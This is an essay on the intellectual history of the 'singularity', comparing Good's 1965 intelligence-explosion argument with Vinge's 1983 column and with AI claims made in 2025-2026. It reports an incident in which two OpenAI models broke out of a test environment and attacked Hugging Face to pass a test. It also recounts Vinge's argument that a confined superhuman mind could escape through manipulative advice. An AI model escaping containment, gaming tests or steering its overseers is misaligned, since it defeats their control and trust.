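Eighteen years before Vinge's column, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that people would build a mind greater than their own and that it would leave them far behind. Good had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is 58 pages long and appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a book series for specialists. He first presented the material in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and finished the paper in May 1964.

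According to Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good had described the mechanism in 1959 but had not yet named it. Even earlier, in 1951, Turing had suggested that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good states the argument in three sentences and 89 words, about the length of the passage that people quote from Vinge. It has five steps:

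1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

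The definition makes the third step seem to follow automatically. People designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than any of them, so it should be able to design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, unless machines reach some highest possible level. Good compares the machine with any single person, but a large team would probably have built it. This leaves a small gap in the argument, because the machine could be a better designer than each member of the team but a worse one than the team as a whole.

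The fourth step has a bigger gap, because Good doesn't show how much better each successor would be. If each machine is 10 per cent more capable than the one that designed it, then after fifty generations the latest is about 117 times as capable as the first. If the improvement instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines keep getting better for ever, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first. Both cases fit Good's first three steps, but only the first case is an explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this problem as a question about the returns on investing intelligence in making more intelligence.

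Good answered two other objections. One came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation to support this step from human-level intelligence to something far above it. Vinge took the same step in his 1993 paper, writing that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, "there is little doubt" that more intelligent beings could follow shortly afterwards.

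The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

### Survival, value and the condition about control

Good opens the paper with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He gave his first talk on the subject in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, which may explain the urgency. He gives little support for this claim. He says such machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" and would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. James Barrat, in a book extract published by Gizmodo, points out that writers on AI regularly quote the three-sentence argument but usually leave out this opening. Barrat also reports that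 by 1998 Good suspected "extinction" should replace "survival".

Good was less one-sided in 1965 than his first sentence suggests. To value the machine, he borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He called this sum a keynes and valued the machine at perhaps a million keynes, or a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would raise more than £100 million, a thousandth of a keynes, to build it. On those figures, the project would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

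But Good adds that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, and he mentions that the human race might become redundant. If success were equally likely to bring a gain of one megakeynes or a loss of one, its expected value would be zero, and the money would not be justified however likely success was. So the financial case depends on whether people can control the machine.

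Good deals with control in an odd condition attached to his fifth step. People are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they have to trust it before they know how to control it. The condition makes more sense if the first machine is docile and people want its advice about later ones, but they would still need some way to check the advice. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, it takes a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Advice on controlling a superior mind may be harder to check, since people might discover a mistake only after relying on it.

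Good's condition about docility tends to be left out when his argument is repeated. Eliot (2020), in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, ends the quotation at "the last invention that man need ever make", putting a full stop where Good has a comma and the words about docility. Good also omits the condition when he repeats the argument in his conclusions, where he writes that an ultraintelligent machine will more probably than not be built "within the twentieth century", and that it will be the last invention people need make.

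### What fills the rest of the paper

Most of Good's 58 pages are about the brain. He starts from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies, groups of neurons that keep one another active briefly after something sets them off. He adds smaller groups, called subassemblies, which can be active without the person's awareness, and uses them to explain how people recall things and what it is for a sentence to have meaning.

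Good's account of meaning shows why he thought this would help an engineer. If people could express every idea in a hundred sentences and the brain stored each sentence separately, it would need 10,000 links to connect two ideas, because it would have to link every sentence for one to every sentence for the other. If it stored the two meanings instead, it would need one link. Good concluded that a machine that uses language well would have to work with meanings too.

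Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network and to learn through reward and punishment, much as a child does. He also thought it would need to do many things at once. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, all able to work at the same time, and he expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain. At that speed, a machine that did one thing at a time would match only about a million neurons, or one five-thousandth of the cortex. Good suggested connecting the machine's parts with tiny radio transmitters. He offered no blueprint, and wrote that there would be none until "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

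In his 1965 paper, Good made technical claims that specialists could dispute in detail. A neuroscientist could challenge what he wrote about subassemblies, and an engineer what he wrote about radio transmitters, without taking a view on the future of humanity. The passage people quote from Vinge's column contains no such claims.

### The two texts side by side

| | Good, 1965 | Vinge's column, 1983 |
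|---|---|---|
| Definition | A machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity | "Intelligences greater than our own", without a measure of how much greater |
| Cause | People build the first machine | People create the first such minds |
| Feedback | Machines design still better machines | None in the quoted passage |
| Route | Probably a very large artificial neural network | Unpredictable and "not important" |
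| Date | More likely than not by the end of 2000 | "Soon" |
| Control | Possible if the machine is docile enough to explain how | Not mentioned in the quoted passage |
| Effect on human knowledge | Nobody can imagine the new society or guess how later machines will work | The world passes "far beyond our understanding" |
| Audience | Computer specialists | Several hundred thousand buyers of a popular magazine |

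### What Vinge put in

The column's most successful addition is the name "singularity". Good's term, "intelligence explosion", describes a process and its speed, while "singularity" describes how the change looks to people who can't see past it. Chalmers credits the basic argument to Good and notes that people now often call the explosion "the singularity". Vinge's word has therefore come to refer to a feedback loop that is missing from the passage where the word first appeared. The confusion has since grown, and Eliot finds writers using "singularity" for human-level AI, for superintelligence and for an intelligence explosion, and lists seven definitions that require one or more of the three.

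The limit on foresight is only partly new. Good writes in his conclusions that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way", and in his introduction he asks "who am I to guess" what principles later machines will devise. In 1993, Vinge quoted Good's forecast for the twentieth century but stopped halfway through the sentence, just before Good mentions the explosion and the unimaginable change.

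Still, Vinge took the idea further. Good expected people to understand the first machine fairly well, because they would probably model it on the brain, and he said he couldn't guess only when it came to its descendants. He uses the word "unimaginable" once, then immediately predicts radio transmitters. Vinge puts the limit of our understanding at the arrival of the first greater minds. He also applies that limit to forecasting, which is why he describes science-fiction writers as haunted.

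Vinge's indifference to whether greater intelligence comes from machines or biology is a clearer addition. Good's argument is about machines that design machines, and when Vinge listed possible paths to the singularity in 2005, he put Good's paper under artificial intelligence, just one of those paths. Good did consider biology, though. He thought that people might use DNA in early models, wondered whether a machine with chemical neurons could feel pain, and suggested that some whales might already be ultraintelligent, since a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person. He also expected people and computers working in close partnership to achieve the best intellectual feats until an ultraintelligent machine arrived.

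This difference is connected to the missing feedback. If software designs better software and each generation takes a month, fifty generations take about four years. If biologists raise children's intelligence, and those children have to grow up before they can improve on the method, each generation might take 25 years and fifty would take 1,250. A writer who relies on a fast loop therefore has to care which route people take. Vinge could say that the route didn't matter because, in the quoted passage at least, he wasn't relying on a loop.

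The column's comparison with evolution, known only from later accounts, also gives a different reason from Good's to expect a fast advance. When Good states his argument, he appeals to what a better designer could do and doesn't mention how slowly nature produced the human brain. The comparison is a weaker reason because it doesn't explain why progress would speed up after the first machine, whereas Good's loop does, if it works.

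The column also divides history as a whole into a part that people can understand and a part that they can't. Good writes about humanity's survival and its possible redundancy, but he presents the machine as an invention with enormous consequences and never divides history this way. LessWrong's outline of Vinge's position gives a reason for the division, which is that the human mind has produced all technological and social progress so far. Ulam had reported a similar break in history without mentioning greater minds, and Vinge combined that idea with the greater minds Good had described.

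### What he left out

The column's most serious omission is Good's feedback step, which gives the reader a mechanism. Someone who doubts that building one clever machine would change the world much can follow Good's steps and see why he expects more. The passage in the column offers that reader only an image, a "knotted space-time", without explaining what would cause the change.

Good says little about control, but he at least saw that something had to go right. In the column, Vinge predicts a world that people don't understand, but he doesn't ask whether they could still have a say in it. He made up for this in 1993, when he complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The complaint is slightly unfair to Good, who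 had raised the possibility that humans would become redundant, and it applies more strongly to the most famous lines of Vinge's own column.

Vinge also argued in 1993 that locking such a machine up wouldn't work. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed confining such minds and examining their results, but the example is also a problem for Good's plan to ask the machine for advice.

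Vinge was no more hopeful about building rules into the machine. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He had more sympathy for the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributed to Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A superhuman mind might have some reason to follow this rule if it expected to meet or build a greater mind. Vinge admitted that the benefit was hard to put into words and that most of his friends didn't believe in it.

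The third omission is a probability estimate. Vinge wrote "soon", which is too vague to score against what happened. Good gave a chance of more than one half that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of 2000, and none was. That counts against him, though less than it may seem. Suppose Good had meant 60 per cent and a sceptic had said 10 per cent. The sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance to what actually happened and Good gave it 40 per cent, so somebody who had trusted them equally in 1965 should have favoured the sceptic by nine to four in 2001.

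### Whether Good's argument already makes the future unknowable

Good's method of proof doesn't establish Vinge's conclusion, although it seems to need only one more step. Predicting events is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be far better at it than any person. The machine would therefore understand more than people do, but people could still understand as much as they did before.

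Explaining things is also an intellectual activity, so by the same reasoning the machine would do it better than any person. Good expected it to teach people, and wanted it to be fluent in ordinary language so that it and its instructor could each teach the other rapidly, with the instructor teaching first. His condition about control also assumes that people could understand at least some of what it told them, just as a patient has to understand the instructions for a medicine but not how it works. If that condition holds, the future wouldn't be completely beyond human understanding.

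The machine could pass on only a limited amount to people. Good estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. If machines produced a million new results a day, they would reach that limit in ten days, even if each result were easy to follow. This supports Vinge's milder claim, that progress would become less understandable. To get the stronger claim from Good's premises, Vinge would have to add that some of the machine's ideas can't be explained to people at all, which is the point he and Hanson argued over.

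### An explosion, or one greater mind

Vinge's conclusion doesn't logically depend on an intelligence explosion, and he often talked as if the first greater-than-human mind were enough. Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet includes his 1995 remark about machines smarter than any human: "And that's it. That's the end of the human era". In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that it would make further progress harder to understand. He called extremely fast progress "just a plausible side effect".

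Vinge was less consistent in his 1993 paper. He calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", then a few pages later describes "the intellectual runaway" the same way. He also states Good's loop there, ten years after the column, writing that he sees no reason why the new minds wouldn't create still more intelligent ones, on a still shorter time scale.

A single greater mind may not be enough in practice to put events beyond human understanding. Suppose a laboratory built one mind as far above the best living physicist as that physicist is above an average student, and nobody ever built a better one. The mind would publish startling papers, and specialists might need years to catch up, as they did with Newton's work. They might never understand some of the results. But people with familiar motives would still cause most of what happened in the world, and historians could describe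 it.

The outcome would be different if the owners made a million copies of the mind, or if it took charge of governments and factories, and neither requires it to design a better mind. But greater numbers and speed might not produce the kind of world Vinge had in mind. In 1993 he doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever arrive at a human insight. By the same reasoning, a million fast copies of a human-level mind might do an enormous amount of work that people could follow if they had the time. The strong claim requires a mind much deeper than ours.

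Good defines his machine as one that "far" surpasses every human, so it is well ahead of us before it designs anything. Vinge's phrase allows the first greater mind to be only slightly better than the best human one. If it is, he needs Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, or something else that widens the gap, to get to a world far beyond our understanding.

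### Whether Vinge had read Good by 1983

There is no direct evidence of whether Vinge had read Good's paper when he wrote the column. He cited it in 1993, with its volume and page numbers, but didn't say when he first read it. The lines people quote from the column don't mention Good or borrow his phrases, but that proves little because the column is a short opinion piece.

In the source notes to his 1993 paper, Vinge asks for help finding where Good had published the Meta-Golden Rule, and says he has "the clear recollection of hearing about it sometime in the 1960s". If his memory was right, he knew some of Good's thinking about superior minds well before the column. But he could have heard about the rule without reading the 58-page paper that contains Good's 1965 argument.

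Vinge may also have come across the 1965 paper only later, when he wrote his essay for NASA. In a 2001 interview reprinted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he says that in that essay he "also tried to look at precursors". He didn't need Good's paper to reach his own position, which grew out of his work on "Bookworm, Run!". Good himself found it curious that people so seldom made the point about an intelligence explosion "outside of science fiction", and Vinge had spent his time in science fiction.

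Vinge never claimed to have had the idea before Good. In 1993 he quoted Good at length to show what people already recognised in the 1960s, and he listed his own column with three works of fiction as examples of how that awareness had spread. In 1983 he had quite possibly heard of Good but not read the paper. If so, the lack of a feedback loop in the column's best-known lines is not evidence that he considered Good's argument and chose to leave it out.

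## How little notice the column drew before 1993

Several hundred thousand people bought the January 1983 *Omni*, but web searches turn up no published response to Vinge's column from the next six years. *Omni* printed readers' letters, which the contents page of its July 1990 issue lists under "Communications". A reply to a January column would probably have appeared in the spring, but searches for letters from those months find nothing about Vinge. Searches for mentions in the 1983 issues of SF-LOVERS Digest, or in the late 1980s on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, also find nothing.

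This is weak evidence that nobody replied. A web search can find a printed letter only if somebody has scanned the page and put its text online. The searches didn't cover the printed spring 1983 issues, where a reply is most likely to be, or the books on AI and the future that came out between 1983 and 1992.

Suppose there was an even chance that Omni printed a letter about the column, and that a web search would find such a letter one time in five. A search that found nothing would lower the probability from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. Reading the letters pages and finding nothing, with a 95 per cent chance of noticing a letter if it was there, would instead lower it from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. An afternoon reading the relevant issues in a library would therefore settle more than further web searches.

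The lack of any known mention in SF-LOVERS Digest is slightly stronger evidence that the column drew little notice, because the Digest's contributors had argued about "True Names" only weeks before the column came out. They were the readers most likely to discuss a page by Vinge about superhuman minds. But a web search can miss messages there too.

### The next quotation, six years later

The next example after the column in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction comes from Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", in the April 1989 *Analog*, where a character defines the Singularity by the speed of change and gets Vinge's name wrong. The mistake could be the character's, Stiegler's or the typesetter's. Nothing in the quotation shows that Stiegler had seen the column, and he could have found the idea in Vinge's fiction, where it had appeared by then.

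The next example is from spring 1994, a year after Vinge gave his paper at the NASA symposium. A writer in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* describes enthusiasm for the Singularity as an illness whose victims call microelectronics "doomed" and genetic engineering "Obsolete". In 1989 Stiegler's character had to ask whether the listener had ever heard of Singularity, but by 1994 a writer could make fun of people who wouldn't stop talking about it.

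The dictionary has one example from the ten years after the column's publication and three from 1994 to 1997. That fits the view that the word spread mainly after the 1993 paper, but the sample is tiny and unsystematic, because volunteers send in examples they happen to come across. One volunteer, Malcolm Farmer, supplied or suggested three of the four examples from 1989 to 1997, so the gap after 1983 may partly reflect what Farmer had been reading.

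### Where early enthusiasts found the idea

Better evidence comes from people who took up the idea in the 1990s and said where they had found it. Many of them were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The best organised group, the Extropians, had a journal, an institute and a busy mailing list.

More (2001), the institute's president, posted an updated list of the movement's vocabulary, which had first appeared almost ten years earlier. He credited words carefully, dating several to the month and one to the day. He credited "singularity" to "Vernor Vinge, 1986". The column had appeared three years before that, but 1986 was the year of *Marooned in Realtime*, the novel that did most to develop Vinge's idea in the 1980s. The entry could have changed since the first version, though More described the 2001 revision as a quick edit that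 removed a few terms.

The same novel came up in November 1996, when Yudkowsky proposed that the mailing list write a form letter to spread the idea of the Singularity to as many people as possible. Finney answered that Vinge had invented the term in *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky doubted this because he had first seen the term in Vinge's postscript to "Bookworm, Run!", a story that Vinge reprinted in a 1987 collection. Damien Sullivan, another list member, thought Yudkowsky was probably right. All three were among the idea's keenest followers, but none of them mentioned Omni in the exchange. Two years later Finney confirmed that he had first learned of the concept from the novel.

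Stewart Brand, who published the magazine version of the 1993 paper, came to the idea the same way. In an introduction to *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, he wrote that it had "haunted me" since *Marooned in Realtime*. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, draws on the novel's afterword and the 1993 paper. He says Vinge put a plague war into the novel to hold back progress, and quotes his explanation: "I needed civilization to last long enough to hang a plot on it." Vinge had made the same remark about nuclear war in the column, but Broderick's readers met it through the novel.

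These people had no reason to hide a magazine column's influence on them, so their accounts are good evidence about their own reading. The accounts are less useful as evidence about everyone else, because they come from a handful of science-fiction readers, all writing in 1993 or later. Somebody who read the column in 1983 and thought about it but never wrote anything down would have left no trace.

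### Why a page so many people saw was hard to cite

A large readership doesn't necessarily lead to many citations. Suppose 500,000 people read the page and one in 10,000 of them published something about the future of AI in the next ten years. That makes 50 authors. If one in 50 of them remembered the column and could find it again, it would be cited once.

The column was hard to find again. Vinge's own bibliography gives its title as "First Word", the heading that page carried every month, so anyone searching an index of titles for "singularity" or "artificial intelligence" would have missed it. A reader who remembered only that it had appeared in Omni in the early 1980s might have had to check sixty issues, from January 1980 to December 1984. That would take two hours at two minutes an issue, but the reader would first need a library that had kept all sixty issues of a popular magazine.

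Researchers also find older work by following references, but the column cited nothing. Someone using a citation index to find later publications that cited Good's 1965 paper would not have found the column, even though anyone interested in Good would have wanted to read it. References could lead to the column only from later work that cited it, and at first there doesn't seem to have been any.

An author who found the column would have had little to dispute, because its well-known lines contain no evidence and no date.

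### How the 1993 paper took its place

Vinge supplied both in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which restates the column's main claims. He left out the nuclear war, perhaps because the Cold War had ended. The table shows what he added.

| | Best-known lines of the column, 1983 | Paper, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to greater minds | None named | AI, computer networks, human-computer interfaces and biology |
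| Evidence | None | Decades of steady improvement in computer hardware |
| Date | "Soon" | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Forerunners | Unnamed science-fiction writers | Von Neumann and Good |
| Danger | People stop understanding the world | Human extinction, or possibly something worse |

Vinge reports on an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where participants disagreed about how far computers were behind the brain. One minority thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons did much more computing than most people believed, so the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. The majority agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years.

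If computers double in power every 18 months, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or 15 years, which gives 2007. A factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years, which gives 2042. Moravec's range runs from 2002 to 2032, and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 fits just inside it. Vinge doesn't say he chose his window this way. He thought that if the gap really was a factor of ten billion, hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come.

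His predictions were also much more frightening than the column's famous lines. He called the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility" and added that it might not be the scariest. He thought a world run by superhuman minds would still use minds of about human ability as components in larger systems. Some might only process signals, while others might be quite like people but with a single-minded dedication to their task that would put a person "in a mental hospital in our era".

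Vinge listed projects for readers who wanted to act on his ideas. He thought that strengthening human intelligence with computers was probably an easier way to reach superhuman ability than building AI from nothing, and he suggested, for example, letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He had hoped this approach would be clearly safer, but admitted he couldn't show that it was. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

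The paper was also far easier to get hold of. NASA included it in the symposium's proceedings and on its technical reports server. A slightly changed version came out in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, because Brand had asked Vinge for an article on the singularity and Vinge replied that he had just presented one. At the top of the original, Vinge gave everyone permission to copy, translate and distribute the whole text in any medium, provided they kept the notice. Volunteers could therefore put it on their own websites without asking, and many people who heard about it could read it a minute later. Vinge mentions on his website that he has heard of translations into Belorussian and Punjabi.

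It is hard to tell how much of the 1993 paper's success came from its content and how much from free copying, because Vinge changed both at once. Free copying can't be the whole explanation, since plenty of free papers from that year have no readers today.

Vinge himself did little to send readers back to the column. In the NASA version of his 1993 paper, it is the last of thirty numbered sources, though only because the list is alphabetical. The magazine version, *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, does not cite the column in its text and lists it last under "Other Sources". In both versions he introduces the name as if for the first time, writing that it is "fair to call this event a singularity". Someone who read only the paper would naturally conclude that Vinge had named the singularity in 1993.

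Vinge's idea had been in print for ten years when he remarked, in the NASA version of his 1993 essay, that new ideas could take decades to enter the general culture when he began writing, but that now "the lead time seems more like eighteen months".

### Wrong dates

Some later writers thought Vinge first named the singularity in 1993. *Will Computers Take Over the World?* (2014), a web page for the public radio programme Studio 360, says he named the scenario in "a serious academic paper" that year. The paper does date from 1993, but Vinge had already used the name in his 1983 Omni essay.

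History of Information, which misdates the column to January 1993, also says Vinge used the name for the creation of "the first ultraintelligent machine", which is Good's term. It gives the paper's title as "What is the Singularity?", which is the heading of the paper's first part. Its account of the paper comes partly from a Wikipedia article consulted in May 2009. A paper published in 2025 makes the opposite mistake and dates *The Coming Technological Singularity* to 1983. Anyone who trusted that date would credit Vinge with the hardware trend and the 2005 to 2030 window a decade before he published them.

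A wrong date can be a simple slip, especially when 1983 and 1993 differ by one digit. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database dates "True Names" to both 1981 and 1983 in a single record, and confusion with another text doesn't explain that error. But all three mistakes about the singularity treat the column and the paper as one event, or nearly so. People make this mistake more easily when they have read one of the two texts and only heard of the other.

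### The scan of page 10

The column was never completely lost. Vinge mentioned it in his 2001 Locus interview, giving the magazine, year and length, and this may be how it got into the Historical Dictionary. A contributor called Treesong sent both the interview and the column to the dictionary, whose research notes list the interview first. Chalmers also cited the column in 2010. But most people who wanted to read it had to find an old copy of the magazine.

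Socrates posted the scan on 14 May 2012, after Josh Calder, who ran FutureAtlas.com, found the issue. Within six months, readers could also see the column through the Internet Archive, a free digital library. MetaFilter's *OMNI Magazine Downloadable from Internet Archive* (2012), a discussion that began on 1 November, mentioned that Omni could be downloaded there. Two days later, The Loop (2012) quoted a report in The Verge that the archive had held "a near-complete run" since early autumn. Open Culture's *Omni, the Iconic Sci-Fi Magazine, Now Digitized in High-Resolution and Available Online* (2017) announced sharper copies.

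After that, anyone could check Vinge's wording and the date in a few minutes, though the radio programme and the 2025 paper show that some people didn't. *Vernor Vinge obituary* (2024) gives the events in the right order, with Vinge coining the term at the AI association's 1982 meeting and then expanding on it in a magazine editorial. But it describes the singularity as the "increasingly rapid acceleration of AI", which is closer to what Stiegler's character said in 1989 than to what Vinge wrote on page 10.

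## The column's claims compared with AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several heads of large technology companies said that the singularity had begun or was about to begin. Most of them meant very fast change, as Stiegler's character did in 1989. Vinge's prediction in the column was more specific. He expected minds greater than ours and a world we could no longer understand.

### Who says that it has begun

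Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made three statements about whether the singularity has arrived, and they are not quite consistent. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." On a podcast in July 2026, he said that people were now "in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). On another podcast, released on 6 December, he said they were "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). Someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity, so the first and third statements could both be right, but the second would then have been premature.

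Altman's essay describes progress as gradual, following an exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". This is close to what Moravec told Vinge in 1982, and it is true of exponentials. If something doubles every year, then at any date it will be about a thousand times bigger in ten years and was about a thousand times smaller ten years ago. Because the curve looks the same from every date, its shape is not evidence that the singularity began in 2025 rather than 1995 or 2055. Altman also predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. His confidence seems inconsistent with the idea that we are inside an event horizon, which implies that the future is hard to predict.

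His December remarks are closer to the column. He wanted governments to limit how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He treated the loss of understanding as a danger that people could still prevent, whereas Vinge expected it to happen once greater minds existed.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X in July 2026, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He was replying to a list of recent AI feats, which 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* reproduces. The list includes two mathematical conjectures that AI had helped disprove and an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked the company to get material that would help them pass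 the test. Musk added in a post on 31 July that AI already exceeds people in many ways, according to IT之家's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识：人类已迈入AI奇点时代* (2026). That resembles Vinge's first premise, but "in many ways" is a large qualification, since pocket calculators already exceeded people at arithmetic by the 1970s.

In a letter to investors in August 2026, Stripe (2026) put the beginning of the singularity at 1 January. The brothers Patrick and John Collison, who run the payments company and signed the letter with a colleague, called the word "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked". They said they had simply seen a sharp change in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new companies. CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity* quotes his earlier, more cautious view that there was "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on early 2026 as the singularity's first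 quarter. His evidence was that more businesses had joined Stripe in 2025 than in earlier years and that they were doing better on average. But a boom in new companies can happen without a greater-than-human mind, as it did when the web spread in the 1990s.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended a Google conference in May 2026 by saying humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), he said that to him the word means "the era that we're in". He admitted in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he had chosen terms that were "a little bit provocative" to make governments and economists prepare. He still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at almost any mental task, around 2030. If AI won't match people until then, the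 greater-than-human minds Vinge wrote about don't exist yet. Hassabis gave a version in June that fits this forecast better, saying he expects people to realise ten years from now that they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to Vinge. On 17 October 2026 he told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. He published the lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon", in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). In it he quoted Vinge's 1993 paper, not the column. In issue 480 he defined the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them.

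Clark's definition includes the loss of understanding, but in the mild form that Vinge had found easier to defend in 1998. The definition doesn't require greater-than-human minds, since enough ordinary scientists could publish faster than anyone could read. But Clark seems to think such minds are here or nearly here. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* that, the day before the lecture, Clark complained that governments regulate his children's toys more strictly than "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job".

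Some critics object to the word "singularity." TechSpot (2026) joked that Stripe must have a different definition, since nobody is worshipping machine overlords yet. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity an AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is independence, which the quoted lines of the column don't mention. But Vinge later said that the "creative impetus" would no longer come from people, which is hard to reconcile with a system that waits for people to give it a task.

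Other critics distrust the speakers. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) finds that many of Altman's statements sound like "hustles" or "pitches". All of these people profit if investors think AI is momentous. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that Stripe's letter also makes a case for staying a private company. Salesmanship can't fully explain their claims, though, because Altman and Clark were by then asking for limits on what they sell. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead thanks Altman for the essay but objects that it reassures readers when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

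### Whether greater minds exist yet

AI has now solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Mathematicians had been unable to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread out, since 1859, until a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult problems selected by professional mathematicians, the best score rose from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 94 per cent in October 2026, according to Clark.

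Clark's lecture also describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. The organisers then found that several of its apparent mistakes were errors in the experts' answers, and after corrections the model had 49 out of 50. The physicist Suvrat Raju knew of no individual who could solve any significant fraction of the problems without AI. A physicist usually knows one or two specialities well, so the result shows a breadth that no person has. It is weaker evidence of depth, because an expert had been able to set each problem and, errors aside, answer it.

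The same model did badly on things that people find easy. Humanity's Sixth Sense tests the ability to work out what a picture or video implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 53.6. Realtime-Bench has games and web tasks that require acting in time, such as buying a ticket before it sells out. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on that test too, but it was only 36 per cent. When the testers stopped the clock while the models thought, the better ones scored 70 or 80 per cent, so most of their failures came from slowness. Both results date from the autumn of 2026, and scores on such tests have been rising fast.

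It isn't obvious how much these failures should count. Leonhard Euler was almost blind for his last seventeen years and would have failed the bookcase test, yet he remained the leading mathematician in Europe. But Euler could still run a household, judge a colleague's character and decide what was worth working on. The column's argument needs minds that exceed the best human minds in general ability, because they have to take over the direction of events, which requires more than mathematical skill. Altman himself estimated in July that AI could automate roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the work that people now do, according to IT之家, which would leave people doing most of it.

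Vinge's first premise is true in some subjects but not yet in general. In 1983, hardly anyone could have claimed even that much. In the lines people quote, he doesn't seem to have considered this situation, and treats "intelligences greater than our own" as either existing or not. An intelligence that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but misjudge a bookshelf is hard to reconcile with either his position or his critics'.

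### Forty-four years of "soon"

Almost 44 years have passed since the column came out, so "soon" was wrong if it meant ten or twenty years. Whether it was wrong altogether depends on forecasts that still differ by more than a decade.

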